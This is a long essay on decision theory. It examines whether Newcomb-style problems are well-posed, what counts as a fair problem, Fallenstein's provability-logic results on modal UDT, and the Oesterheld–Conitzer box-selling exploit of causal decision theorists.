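In Problem 1, taking both boxes is the best strategy whatever c is, so the only solution is that c is "two boxes", and everyone wins $1,000. If the simulation instead counts as another call to s, there is no equation to solve, because `world(s, s)` has a value for every s. The circularity is harmless on either reading, although the amounts won differ. An equation of this kind can also have several solutions, or none.

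### Must Omega tell its simulations the truth?

Omega's reputation for honesty creates a different regress. If its announcement is also true when the simulated agent hears it, Omega must have run an earlier simulation, and another before that, without end.

Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested several fixes. Omega's reputation comes from its dealings with real players, so perhaps it is honest only with them. But then a player who might be simulated can't rely on what she hears, and if she ignores all of it, she has no reason to leave the second box behind. Omega could instead add drnickbone's disclaimer that the listener may be a simulation, or describe every role in the third person without saying which one the listener has. Or it could say only that the boxes hold what they would hold if it had presented the problem to a TDT agent. That statement is true only if the problem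 has a solution, so it depends on the answer to the circularity objection.

None of these changes requires an endless series of computations. Omega can stop the simulation once the agent has chosen, so it does not need to work out what the simulated boxes would have contained. The regress affects only whether the announcement is true.

One reader tried to end the regress by having Omega simulate a TDT agent on the *ordinary* Newcomb problem. This works, but it changes the problem and its answer. The simulated agent takes one box, so the real TDT player, who knows her problem is different, can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. drnickbone's result holds only if the simulated agent and the real player can't tell their situations apart.

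### No stable choice among ten boxes

Problem 2 produces an equation with no solution. Omega puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes the simulated agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie. Suppose the simulated agent follows a theory that treats the money's location as fixed and recommends the best response to it.

If the money is in box 7, the theory recommends taking box 7 with certainty. But if the simulated agent is certain to take box 7, the other nine boxes tie at probability zero and the money goes in box 1. The theory then recommends box 1, which puts the money in box 2. It then recommends box 2, which puts the money back in box 1. Wherever the money is, the theory recommends a choice that would put it in a different box.

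Uncertainty about the location doesn't provide a stable answer either. An agent that thought all ten boxes equally likely to hold the money would be willing to choose evenly among them. All ten would then tie, and anyone who knew the rule could work out that the money was in box 1.

A theory that ranks strategies doesn't have this difficulty. If the player and the simulated agent take the boxes with the same probabilities p₁, …, p₁₀, her expected payoff is

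W(p₁, …, p₁₀) = $1,000,000 × min(p₁, …, p₁₀).

This function has exactly one value for every strategy, and its highest value is $100,000, when all ten probabilities are 0.1. The problem is therefore well-posed in the strategy model, even though a theory of best responses yields no consistent recommendation.

There is no fixed point because Omega's rule is discontinuous. When the probabilities are equal, a tiny change in one of them can move the money to another box. A reader correctly guessed that a fixed point would exist if Omega instead ran the simulation many times and counted the choices. The probability that each box holds the money would then vary smoothly with the agent's probabilities, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of probabilities is a best response to the locations it produces. If Omega ran a thousand simulations and the agent never took some box,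 the money would always be in a box that came up zero times. The agent's most likely box would almost never be one of those, so taking it could not be a best response. At a fixed point, the agent must therefore have some chance of taking each box, and it is willing to do so only if all the boxes are equally likely to hold the money. Everyone then has a 10% chance of finding it, so the other players lose their advantage over TDT players.

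In the comments, drnickbone suggests that if Omega simulates a CDT agent under its original rule, the agent might try to simulate itself and never finish. If Omega could prove this, it would conclude that the agent takes each box with probability zero, and would put the money in box 1. A real CDT player could work that out and take box 1, but then the simulated agent should have been able to do the same.

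The puzzle arises because "a CDT agent" doesn't specify a complete program. A reader who had proposed one specific version of CDT first expected it to choose evenly among the boxes, then decided that it would fail to derive anything and fall back on a default. Any default gives the problem an outcome. If the default is box 4, the money is in box 1 and the CDT player wins nothing.

Another reader proposed considering only procedures that can be stopped at any moment and still return a choice. Each procedure X then becomes a family of programs, X-t, where t is the time allowed, and Omega must simulate a player with the same time limit as the real one. Every program in the family halts, so each has an outcome. The shared limit also prevents what drnickbone regards as cheating, in which a player bases her choice on a digit of pi that the simulated agent has time to compute and she does not.

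### Names and numbers left open

Many programs could implement TDT, but a world program has to call a particular one, so Omega's statement that it simulated "an agent running TDT" might describe many different problems.

An ambiguous description is harmless when every program that fits it leads to the same outcome. In Problem 1, every version of TDT that treats the simulated choice as linked to its own takes one box, so the opaque box is full whichever version Omega ran. In Problem 2, the version matters. Omega puts the money in box 1 if it ran a version that picks each box with equal probability, and in box 2 if it ran one that always takes box 1. Omega can remove the ambiguity by revealing the code. It can also say that it drew the program from a known distribution, which gives each of the player's strategies a definite expected payoff even though she doesn't know which program Omega ran.

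Readers disagreed about how much precision to demand. One thought it pointless to argue about a decision problem that nobody had formalized, because nobody could check the arguments. Another answered that mathematicians had studied continuity and the real numbers fruitfully long before anyone defined them rigorously, and that people find good definitions through informal arguments. Both positions are compatible with requiring anyone who says a theory loses to check first that it loses under every reasonable way of completing the description.

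The predictor's record can be ambiguous in the same way. Neal discusses an objection by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who took "highly accurate" to mean only that most forecasts are right. Suppose 99% of players take one box and the predictor forecasts one box for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, yet every two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. Even EDT would recommend taking both boxes. If the predictor is instead 99% accurate both for one-boxers and for two-boxers, EDT recommends one box. Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for both groups, since the problem is supposed to be about a predictor with some skill.

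### Players who toss coins

Newcomb's original problem can also fail to fix an outcome. If the player chooses by tossing a fair coin that the predictor can't foresee, no forecast of her act can be right more than half the time, so a description that specifies 99% accuracy has no outcome for her strategy. The transparent version similarly has no outcome for a player who does the opposite of the forecast.

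The usual solution is to add a rule for players who randomize. Nozick's rule leaves the box empty, so the coin-tosser averages $500. Under Aaronson's rule, the probability that the box is filled equals the probability that she takes only that box, so she averages $500,500. In response to a LessWrong guide to decision theory that crazy88 co-wrote, one reader argued that coin-tossers make the problem inconsistent. Another replied that the guide should have included such a rule, but called the omission a "minor technical detail".

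The detail is minor in that either rule leaves always taking one box as the best strategy. But both rules change something else in the description. Neal notes that under Aaronson's rule, the predictor's accuracy can fall to one half. He finds Nozick's rule arbitrary, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. He would rather allow randomizing and require only that the predictor be right with the stated probability overall, as judged before the player knows how her coin landed.

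Whether a player counts as randomizing also depends on the predictor. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know the sum until she works it out, so the choice is effectively random to her. A predictor that simulated her thoughts in enough detail would foresee her choice, and her strategy would have a definite outcome without any special rule.

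### Wolpert and Benford's two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that even the original problem "is not properly posed" because it combines two incompatible games. Newcomb had told Benford, a colleague, that he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a "God-like being".

In their analysis, the player and the predictor don't directly set the choice y and the forecast g. Each sets part of the joint probability P(y, g), and there are two ways to divide it:

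- In the "Fearful" game, P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y). The predictor sets P(g | y), which says how the forecast depends on the choice, and the player sets P(y). Against a perfect predictor, she does best by taking one box, for $1,000,000.
- In the "Realist" game, P(y, g) = P(y | g) P(g). The predictor sets P(g), and the player sets P(y | g), which must be the same for both forecasts because she can't see them. Whatever P(g) is, she does best by taking both boxes.

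Each game has a definite best choice, but nobody can play both at once. Suppose the predictor has accuracy α whichever choice the player makes, with α above ½, and she takes both boxes with probability z. For her choice to be independent of the forecast, the odds that she takes both boxes must be the same whether the forecast was two boxes or one:

αz / [(1 − α)(1 − z)] = (1 − α)z / [α(1 − z)].

Cancelling z and 1 − z leaves α² = (1 − α)², so α must be ½. The player therefore can't be free to choose any z independently of the forecast while the predictor is free to choose its accuracy. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the conflict doesn't depend on perfect prediction, since it arises at almost any level of accuracy. They add that their analysis contains no time variable and would be the same if the predictor "predicted" the choice after seeing it. Realist would then be assuming that the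 player could hide her choice from someone who had just observed it.

Neal rejects the second game as an interpretation of Newcomb's problem, because a forecast that is independent of the choice shows no skill at predicting it. The problem therefore isn't ambiguous between the two games. He adds that a forecast can be correlated with the choice without depending on it causally, and that CDT requires only causal independence. A two-boxer can accept that most people who take both boxes find the opaque box empty. When she compares her options, she uses her overall probability that it is full instead of a separate probability for each choice.

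This is a good answer for causal decision theorists, whose argument never required the independence that Realist assumes. It also leaves the original problem well-posed in the strategy model, at least for players who don't randomize. The algebra above cancelled z and 1 − z, which is allowed only if neither is zero. If the player is certain to take one box, or certain to take both, the two games are compatible. Wolpert and Benford observe in a footnote that, of these two options, taking one box is better and pays $1,000,000 against a perfect predictor. These are the same two strategies, with the same payoffs, that W lists for Newcomb's problem. The incompatibility Wolpert and Benford prove concerns players who randomize, and a rule like Aaronson's removes it by specifying how the forecast responds to them. The remaining dispute is about how a player should evaluate her options, which a more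 precise description can't settle.

### Undefined or merely unwinnable

A problem that nobody can win can still have an outcome. In the $100 example from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the money is in whichever of two boxes a simulation of the player didn't choose, so a player who can't randomize always takes the empty one. Every strategy open to her therefore has exactly one outcome, a payoff of $0. The example resembles the transparent boxes, but there the predictor had nothing it could do if the player did the opposite of the forecast.

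Writing each problem as a program shows the difference. The two-box program runs the simulation, places the money and then calls the player. If the predictor in the transparent-box problem goes by what the player actually does, the program can't start, because it needs her act to fill the box and the contents of the box to determine her act.

If someone built the transparent boxes, the second box would be either full or empty, and a player who did the opposite of the forecast would leave with some amount of money and prove the predictor wrong. The description has no outcome only because it also stipulates that the predictor is right. In the $100 problem, Omega keeps all its promises, but it never promised that the player could win. A reader of that problem remarked that a TDT player who leaves with nothing has still done as well as she could, even though there is $100 in a nearby box.

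## Problems whose payoffs depend on the strategy alone

In a well-posed problem, each strategy s has a definite expected payoff f(s), so a player who picks the strategy with the highest f(s) should do at least as well as anyone else, whatever theory the others follow. This defence against tailored problems is correct, but it assumes that payoffs depend on the strategy alone. It is therefore compatible with the ten-box recipe from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which produces, for any theory that meets its conditions, a problem on which that theory's followers lose to someone.

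### Definitions of a fair problem

In his early writing on TDT, Yudkowsky called a problem *action-determined* if the player's act causally fixes the outcome, or at least the probability of each outcome. He called it *decision-determined* if the outcome depends only on the type of decision she makes. That decision may affect her payoff through other people's forecasts as well as through her act. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. If the predictor broke down more often with players who ran a particular algorithm, the problem would be neither.

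One such exception proves that a problem isn't decision-determined. Proving that a problem is decision-determined is harder, because the algorithm might affect the payoff in some way that nobody has noticed.

Arbital's *Fair problem class*, an entry in an online reference work, similarly defines a fair problem as one whose payoffs depend only on players' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. A problem that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair, but it would be unfair if it paid only players who chose X by alphabetical order. In the notation used here, a problem is fair if any two procedures that carry out the same strategy earn the same expected payoff. The function f exists only if this condition holds.

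Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the player's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". A problem in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem is therefore unfair, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. They accept that no theory can do best in every problem, but suggest that FDT may do at least as well as all its rivals in fair ones. They had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they had no formal definition of fairness.

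The phrase "in the dilemma at hand" makes fairness depend on where one problem ends and another begins. The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* gives an example. Any two different theories must disagree somewhere, so suppose that in Scenario 1 one theory recommends A and the other recommends B. In Scenario 2, Omega lets the player take one of two envelopes. The right envelope holds $1,000. The left one holds $1,000,000 if a simulation of her chose B in Scenario 1, and is otherwise empty.

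Scenario 2 on its own rewards behaviour in another problem. But a single world program could contain both scenarios and give the player an input that identifies which one she is in. Her strategy would then specify a choice for each scenario, and the payoff would depend only on that strategy. Suppose choosing B in Scenario 1 costs her $1,000. A player who would choose B there gets $999,000 more in Scenario 2, so a strategy that chooses B in Scenario 1 is better unless Scenario 1 is at least 999 times as likely as Scenario 2.

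The larger problem is fair, but the player can't solve it without knowing how likely the two scenarios are. A reader of the post called this "a pretty big flaw in UDT" and wanted a theory that needs only a description of the situation the player is actually in. Another reader saw no flaw, arguing that if Omega bases a reward on something the player had no reason to expect, she loses for lack of information, and the best she can do is maximise her expected payoff given what she knows.

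### Why a maximiser is never beaten

Suppose a theory T has its followers adopt a strategy s\* such that f(s\*) ≥ f(s) for every strategy s. A player who follows another theory adopts some strategy r and gets f(r) on average. Since f(r) ≤ f(s\*), she does no better on average than a follower of T, no matter how she arrived at r.

The guarantee applies to average payoffs. When the coin in a counterfactual mugging lands heads, a player who refuses to pay leaves with $100 more than one who pays, even though paying is the better strategy. The proof assumes that everyone has the same strategies available. A rival with a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee may have strategies that a follower of T lacks.

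The proof doesn't answer Schwarz's objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the players who fare best need not be choosing rationally. It does show, however, that nobody can build a fair problem in which T's followers lose to someone else, provided that:

- f has a highest value;
- T's followers can find a strategy that reaches it;
- f stays the same whichever theory the player follows.

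### Problems with no best strategy

With finitely many observations and acts, f has a highest value if it varies continuously with the player's probabilities. If f is not continuous, there may be no best strategy. An example is the predictor that fills the box only if the player takes one box with a probability strictly above one half. Every theory does worse than some other theory in this problem, but a player can make her shortfall as small as she likes by choosing a probability closer to one half, but still above it.

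The loss can be much larger if f has no upper limit. Suppose a player names a whole number and receives that many dollars. Whatever number T recommends, another theory can recommend one a million times larger. The problem is fair because the payoff depends only on the number named, but no theory does best in it.

Sometimes a best strategy exists but no program can carry it out. Suppose the player sees a whole number n, which comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, and wins $1 if she correctly says whether the nth computer program in some fixed list ever halts. The best strategy is to answer correctly every time. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this, so every player who is a program gives at least one wrong answer. Another program could correct that answer, keep the others the same, and earn slightly more on average.

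In a single yes-or-no bet about one program, by contrast, a best strategy is always easy to carry out. Either always saying "yes" or always saying "no" must win, and the difficulty is knowing which. A theory can therefore fail to find the best strategy even when f has only two possible inputs and a rival finds it by luck.

### When the text contains the theory

The assumption that f stays the same fails when the problem's text refers to the theory T. If Omega simulates a follower of T, changing T changes the payoffs, so the function is f_T. For any given T, the problem may still be fair by all the definitions above, because anyone who takes the same boxes gets the same money, whatever her procedure.

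In Problem 1 from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, T's followers can still take both boxes to avoid being beaten, but then everyone gets only $1,000. The proof guarantees only that nobody does better on f_T. That function can still be much worse for T's followers than the one they would have faced under another theory.

In other problems, T cannot recommend a best strategy. Suppose a player must choose act 1 or act 2, without randomizing, and gets $100 if her act differs from the one T recommends in this problem. Whichever act T recommends, the other is best. A trivial program that always chooses the other act reaches the highest value of the resulting f_T, but a player who follows T never does.

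Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this obstacle in a footnote about Fiona, their name for a player who follows FDT. In a game that punishes anyone who acts as Fiona would, she always loses, while players who follow other theories might win. They think it would be fairer to compare her result with a CDT player's result in a game that punishes acting like that player. But they know of no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another.

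One could try replacing the theory's name with "whoever is playing", so that the payoff depends only on the player's strategy and the proof applies. This is easy when the name only specifies whom Omega simulates. It is less clear what to replace if the text contains a million lines of code that happen to behave like Fiona.

### Two results in provability logic

Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, made these limits precise in 2014 and 2015 using provability logic, which adds a symbol □ to ordinary logic. The formula □φ means that Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves φ.

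In Fallenstein's framework, a player has a finite number of acts, and outcomes have a fixed ranking from best to worst. There are no observations, so choosing a strategy just means choosing an act. The main definitions are:

- A *decision problem* P is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, that say which outcome follows from the player's act a. The logic must prove that exactly one of them is true.
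- A *decision theory* T is a list of formulas, one for each act, that say which act the player takes. They may mention the world only inside □, so she can ask what PA proves about the world but can't run it, which avoids an endless loop.
- A problem is *provably extensional* if the logic proves (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)). In other words, two players who take the same act get the same outcome.

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that each theory takes one definite act in each problem. The third definition formalizes fairness, and some problems don't satisfy it. For example, suppose a problem rewards a player if PA can *prove* that she takes act 1. One player always takes act 1, and another takes it if PA is consistent. Assuming PA is consistent, both take act 1, but PA can prove this only about the first player, because it can't prove its own consistency. So only the first player is rewarded, even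 though both behave identically.

Fallenstein shows that no theory in this framework can do best in every fair problem. For any theory T, Fallenstein constructs an "evil" problem that compares the player's act with the act T takes in that same problem. A player whose act matches T's gets the second-best outcome, and any other player gets the best one. The problem is provably extensional, because it only compares the player's act with a fixed one. T's follower always matches, so she always gets the second-best outcome. If she takes act 1, for example, a player who always takes act 2 without any reasoning does better.

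The positive result concerns *modal UDT*, a version of updateless decision theory that searches for proofs. An agent who follows it considers the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she goes through her acts in order and checks whether her axioms prove that taking the act would lead to that outcome. She takes the first act that passes. If no act passes for any outcome, she takes act 1. No real computer could run this search in general, since it requires knowing when no proof exists.

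Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that this player does as well as anyone can if she adds φ to PA as an axiom. Because the problem is fair, each act i leads to a definite outcome f(i), and φ lists the outcome of each act.

For the proof, let i\* be the first act that leads to the best achievable outcome. PA and φ together prove that if the player takes i\*, she gets that outcome, so her search will stop at i\* unless it has already stopped. Suppose it stopped earlier, at some other act i. She would then take i, and since all her axioms are true, what she proved about i would also be true. Either i would lead to an outcome better than the best achievable one, which is impossible, or it would lead to the same outcome and come before i\*, which is also impossible because i\* is the first such act. So she takes i\*.

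The two results are compatible. For every fair problem, some version of modal UDT does best, but no single version does best on all of them, because each version has its own evil problem.

The simplest evil problem has two acts and two outcomes. A player whose only axioms are those of PA looks for a proof that one of her acts leads to the best outcome, and finds none. She then proves that act 1 leads to the second-best outcome and takes it. PA can't prove that she will do this. If it could, it would also prove that she doesn't take act 2, and so that act 2 leads to the best outcome, because an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. She would find that proof first and take act 2, so PA would have proved something false.

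Suppose a second player has one more axiom than the first, which states that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. With it, she can prove that the first player takes act 1. In the first player's evil problem, she therefore concludes that act 2 leads to the best outcome, takes it, and wins. But someone can build another evil problem around her, in which she will do worse than a player with stronger axioms.

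*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* removes the need to choose φ separately for each problem, which may seem like cheating because φ contains the answer. The player can replace this custom list of facts with a sufficiently strong axiom from one standard series, which begins with "PA is consistent" and continues with "PA doesn't prove that PA is inconsistent". How far along the series she must go depends on the problem. She therefore needs a general ability to prove more, and not having it looks much more like a lack of knowledge than a mistake about how to choose.

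### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

The protection applies only to theories that maximise f. CDT doesn't, so its followers can lose even in a fair problem that mentions no theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe one in which a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The player may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast her choice and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. Both believe his forecast is right with probability 0.75, and she has no source of randomness that he can't predict.

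Whichever box she buys contains $3 with probability 0.25, so her expected payoff is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Buying nothing is worth $0. The best strategy is therefore to buy nothing, which EDT also recommends.

CDT recommends buying. The boxes are already full or empty, so a CDT player uses her probability that a box is full *before* taking her own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller forecast B1 and B2, and p₀ her probability that he forecast no purchase. B1 is full unless he forecast B1, so it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. Likewise, B2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be ½ or more. CDT therefore values at least one box at ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, whatever the player believes:

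| Probability of forecast: B1, B2, nothing | CDT's value for B1 | CDT's value for B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | −$0.40 | $1.70 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | $2.00 | $2.00 |

After paying, she agrees with the seller that her box is probably empty. A causal decision theorist might defend her by saying that at least one box always contains $3, so a friend who could see inside would always advise her to buy one. But three times out of four, the friend would recommend a different box from the one she was about to choose.

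Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes his forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel the sale if the player pays him $0.20. A CDT player knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday, and she treats that future purchase like any other event she predicts. She expects to lose $0.25 on it, so she pays $0.20 to prevent it. She is then certain to lose $0.20, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

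Yudkowsky and Soares find a similar failure in Death in Damascus. The player values her life at $1,000,000, and Death can predict everything she does unless she uses a truly random coin, which costs $1 and would give her a 50% chance of survival. A CDT player refuses to buy the coin because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice when she compares her options. She therefore calculates that, even without the coin, she has at least a 50% chance of survival in one of the two cities. Yet if asked what will happen, she says that Death will find her wherever she goes.

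### What defenders of CDT can reply

The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, which makes it harder to object that nobody could predict a CDT player well enough. If he is right with probability ½ + ε, he can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes instead of $3. With 55% accuracy, he could use $2.10. The player would then lose an average of 5.5 cents, while CDT would value at least one box at 5 cents or more above its price. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost, which suggests that people are predictable enough. If the player is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, he can predict it perfectly.

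A coin that the seller can't predict would help, but CDT doesn't require the player to use it. She never strictly prefers tossing it, and if she thinks both boxes are equally good, CDT also allows her to choose alphabetically. The seller can also discourage coin-tossing by emptying both boxes if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause her to lose her dollar, so a CDT player would choose a box without tossing it.

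A defender of CDT might instead dismiss the example as irrelevant, just as driving underwater is an irrelevant test of a car. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they can say little against this, but the example closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Anyone who finds the example irrelevant still needs a different theory for predictable players.

Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that would explain a change in CDT's advice. The seller has already made his forecast, and the player learns nothing new about the boxes. The certain loss therefore can't be excused by pointing out that CDT also changes its advice in Newcomb's problem. There, CDT has the player pay to commit to one box before the predictor examines her and take two boxes afterwards, because she can influence the forecast only before the examination. EDT changes its advice in a similar way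 when the boxes are transparent, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents once she has seen them.

Other defenders would modify CDT. Some accept only ratifiable choices, but none of her three options is ratifiable. If she knows she will buy B1, she should prefer B2, and if she knows she will buy nothing, she should expect money in both boxes, so she should prefer to buy one.

A more promising modification has the player follow the whole plan that CDT would have chosen before her first decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this *policy-CDT*. On Monday, refusing both offers is better than paying the $0.20, so she no longer pays the fee. But the seller has already made his forecast by then, and policy-CDT treats it as fixed when comparing plans, so she still buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. Ranking strategies therefore protects the player only if she ranks them by a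 function in which the forecast changes with the strategy.

Policy-CDT's advice to her also depends on irrelevant earlier choices. In another example from the paper, she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Because her first decision comes before the examination, policy-CDT tells her to take one box. Without the peppermint choice, her first decision would come after the examination, and policy-CDT would tell her to take both boxes.

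One modification of CDT avoids the loss and still two-boxes. The player considers several probability distributions, including one in which B1 is probably empty and one in which B2 is probably empty, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Neither box looks worth $1, so she buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, since that pays $1,000 more under every distribution. This version of CDT picks the best strategy when the seller offers his boxes but not in Newcomb's problem, so the proof doesn't apply to it in general.

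Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is a stronger objection than the complaint that CDT players get less from Newcomb's predictor, because here the player gives up money she could have kept by walking away. But it supports a theory of strategies only if the seller's forecast depends on her strategy. Suppose he bases his forecast on her birthplace, and she doesn't know what the forecast is. Changing her strategy wouldn't change his forecast, so a player who ranks strategies by their effects would also value one of the boxes at $0.50 or more. If people from her birthplace tend to favour the same box, she may buy the empty one. The best strategy is to buy the box the seller didn't expect her to buy, but she can't tell which box that is.

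### Which problems players will meet

If every theory loses somewhere, one could give up on fairness and ask which theory does best in the problems that players are likely to face. *How can we compare decision theories?* takes this view and likens decision theories to strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy that ever cooperates does worse than it could have against an opponent that always defects. A strategy that starts by defecting does worse than it could have against "Grim", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. So no strategy is best against every opponent, but some do better than others against the opponents one expects to meet.

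When payoffs depend on the strategy alone, there is a clear way to score a theory, which is to assign each problem a probability and average the payoffs of the theory's followers. But readers disagreed about where the probabilities should come from. One was interested only in the true distribution of future events, and thought it was easy to invent unrealistic examples against any theory. Another replied that probability is subjective, so there is no true distribution. The choice matters because a theory that does badly in Newcomb's problem could have the highest average if such problems are rare enough.

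Newcomb's problem may be very rare. One reader said that if he seemed to face it, he would suspect a hoax and might take just the $1,000 he could see. Another answered that weaker versions are common, because people often treat others according to what they expect them to do, which is roughly what we mean by a person's character. If these predictors base their predictions on traits, like the realistic ones Neal describes, how common they are wouldn't give us a reason to prefer either CDT or a theory of strategies, since both recommend taking both boxes.

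In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy proposes a stricter test. Realistic agents have to learn how their world works, so she would judge a decision theory together with a method of learning. She argues that in repeated Newcomb problems, any reinforcement learner will come to take one box because that choice earns more. This claim is too strong, because Bell and colleagues showed that a learner that compares acts can end up taking two boxes when the predictor responds to its policy. Her claim holds if the prediction follows the learner's actual choices closely enough.

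Kosoy's test excludes some problems that count as fair under the earlier definitions. Counterfactual mugging is fair by Arbital's definition because the payoff depends only on the player's strategy. But Kosoy points out that an agent couldn't learn from observation that Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. She therefore doubts that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve the problem. If Omega responded to commitments the agent made, the agent could test the rule by making different commitments and comparing the results.

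Abram Demski, replying to Kosoy, agrees that decision-making and learning belong together, but worries that an agent might permanently harm itself by making foolish commitments before it has learned enough. Kosoy answers that commitments should expire after a finite time, which limits the damage. Demski still hopes for a solution without an arbitrary time limit. He also thinks the case for choosing strategies in advance remains strong when the agent's initial beliefs are meaningful, even if nobody has worked out how to extend it to uncertainty about mathematics.

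Averaging over likely problems is also difficult because the probability of facing a problem can depend on the theory a player follows, a point Oesterheld and Conitzer raise in a footnote. The seller of boxes profits from CDT players, so he has a reason to find them and make them offers, while he gains nothing from players who walk away. This counts against keeping CDT on the grounds that Newcomb's problem is so rare that two-boxing loses almost nothing in practice. A theory that is easy to exploit will attract more people who try, so a fair comparison can't use one list of probabilities for every theory.

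## Predictors that must reason about the procedure

A player who maximises f(s) never does worse than a rival, provided that any two procedures with the same strategy earn the same amount. A predictor that rewards alphabetical reasoning deliberately breaks this condition. A predictor whose only goal is accuracy can also break it if it has too little computing power. Neal describes a simulating predictor whose computer is fast enough to finish the player's deliberation before she begins it. A slower predictor has to read her code and infer what it can, which is more for some programs than for others.

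### A player who can run the predictor

Gary Drescher proposed the standard example, *agent simulates predictor*, in April 2010. Vladimir Slepnev presented it to LessWrong readers the following year in *Example decision theory problem*. The boxes and prizes are Newcomb's. The predictor understands how the player's program makes decisions but doesn't have time to run it, while the player has enough time to run the predictor's program from start to finish. Suppose she follows UDT:

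1. She runs the predictor's program and sees whether it fills the opaque box.
2. She has now proved what the box contains. The proof holds whatever she supposes about her own choice, so she treats the forecast as settled.
3. If the box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, the payoffs are $1,000 and $0. She takes both boxes in either case.
4. The predictor can't run all of this, but it can tell from the general design of her program that she will simulate it, treat the result as fixed and take both boxes. It leaves the opaque box empty.
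5. Her simulation shows an empty box, and she leaves with $1,000.

Even a weak predictor correctly forecasts that a player whose entire program is `return "one box"` will take one box, so she wins $1,000,000.

Running the predictor is much like looking into a transparent box. In Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a UDT player who sees the million still leaves the $1,000 behind. But in Dai's formula she is updateless only about her observations. Her "mathematical intuition" can still compute the forecast, and she then gives the other forecast probability zero.

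### Same act, different payoff

A simple version of the weak predictor shows why a strategy alone doesn't determine the payoff. This predictor runs the player's program for N steps. If the program hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes she will take both boxes.

| Program | Act | Forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: answers at once | One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| D: counts to N, then answers | One box | Two boxes | $0 |
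| E: counts to N, then answers | Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,000 |

Programs C and D both return "one box" on every input, so they have the same strategy. But C earns $1,000,000 and D earns $0, so no function f(s) can give the payoffs of both. D also earns less than program E, although one-boxing is the better choice for any player the predictor can follow.

A defender of the strategy model could add the running time t to the description and write the world as W(s, t). That is enough here, because the payoff depends only on the player's answer and how long she takes to give it, but it isn't enough for a predictor that looks for proofs. Such a predictor can easily prove that program D will take one box, since its counting loop obviously ends. Now take a program F that checks a long list of even numbers and takes both boxes if it finds one above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody has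 found such a number. If the list contains none, F takes one box, but the predictor may have no way to prove this without checking the whole list. D can count for exactly as long as F runs, so the two programs can have the same strategy and running time but receive different amounts.

For this predictor, W needs the program itself, or at least some measure of how hard its behaviour is to verify. The predictor tries to work out the player's act from her code, which is its only evidence, and has no preference for any style of reasoning. The player can therefore improve her payoff by being easier to predict, which gives a theory that outputs procedures an advantage over one that outputs strategies.

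### Trusting the predictor

Greater computing power doesn't always hurt the player in this way. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two formal cases. In each, one side can search proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic (PA), while the other can search only proofs up to length N but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything PA proves is true.

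Omega fills the box if it finds a proof that the player will take one box. As in modal UDT, the player searches for proofs about her own actions, starting with the best payoff, $1,001,000.

In the first case, the player uses ZFC and Omega uses PA. If N is large enough, she can prove that she takes one box exactly when PA proves that she does. If PA proves it, she takes one box because PA is sound. If she takes one box, PA can prove it by writing out every step of her search, which is finite. She therefore proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. She can't find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, because she would then take both boxes, Omega would prove this and leave out the $1,000,000, and ZFC would be inconsistent. So she takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

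In the second case, Omega's search is the finite one instead of the player's. Its steps can therefore be written out in PA, and the player finds a proof of what is in the box. If it is full, she proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, she proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. She takes both boxes either way. Omega can prove this in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

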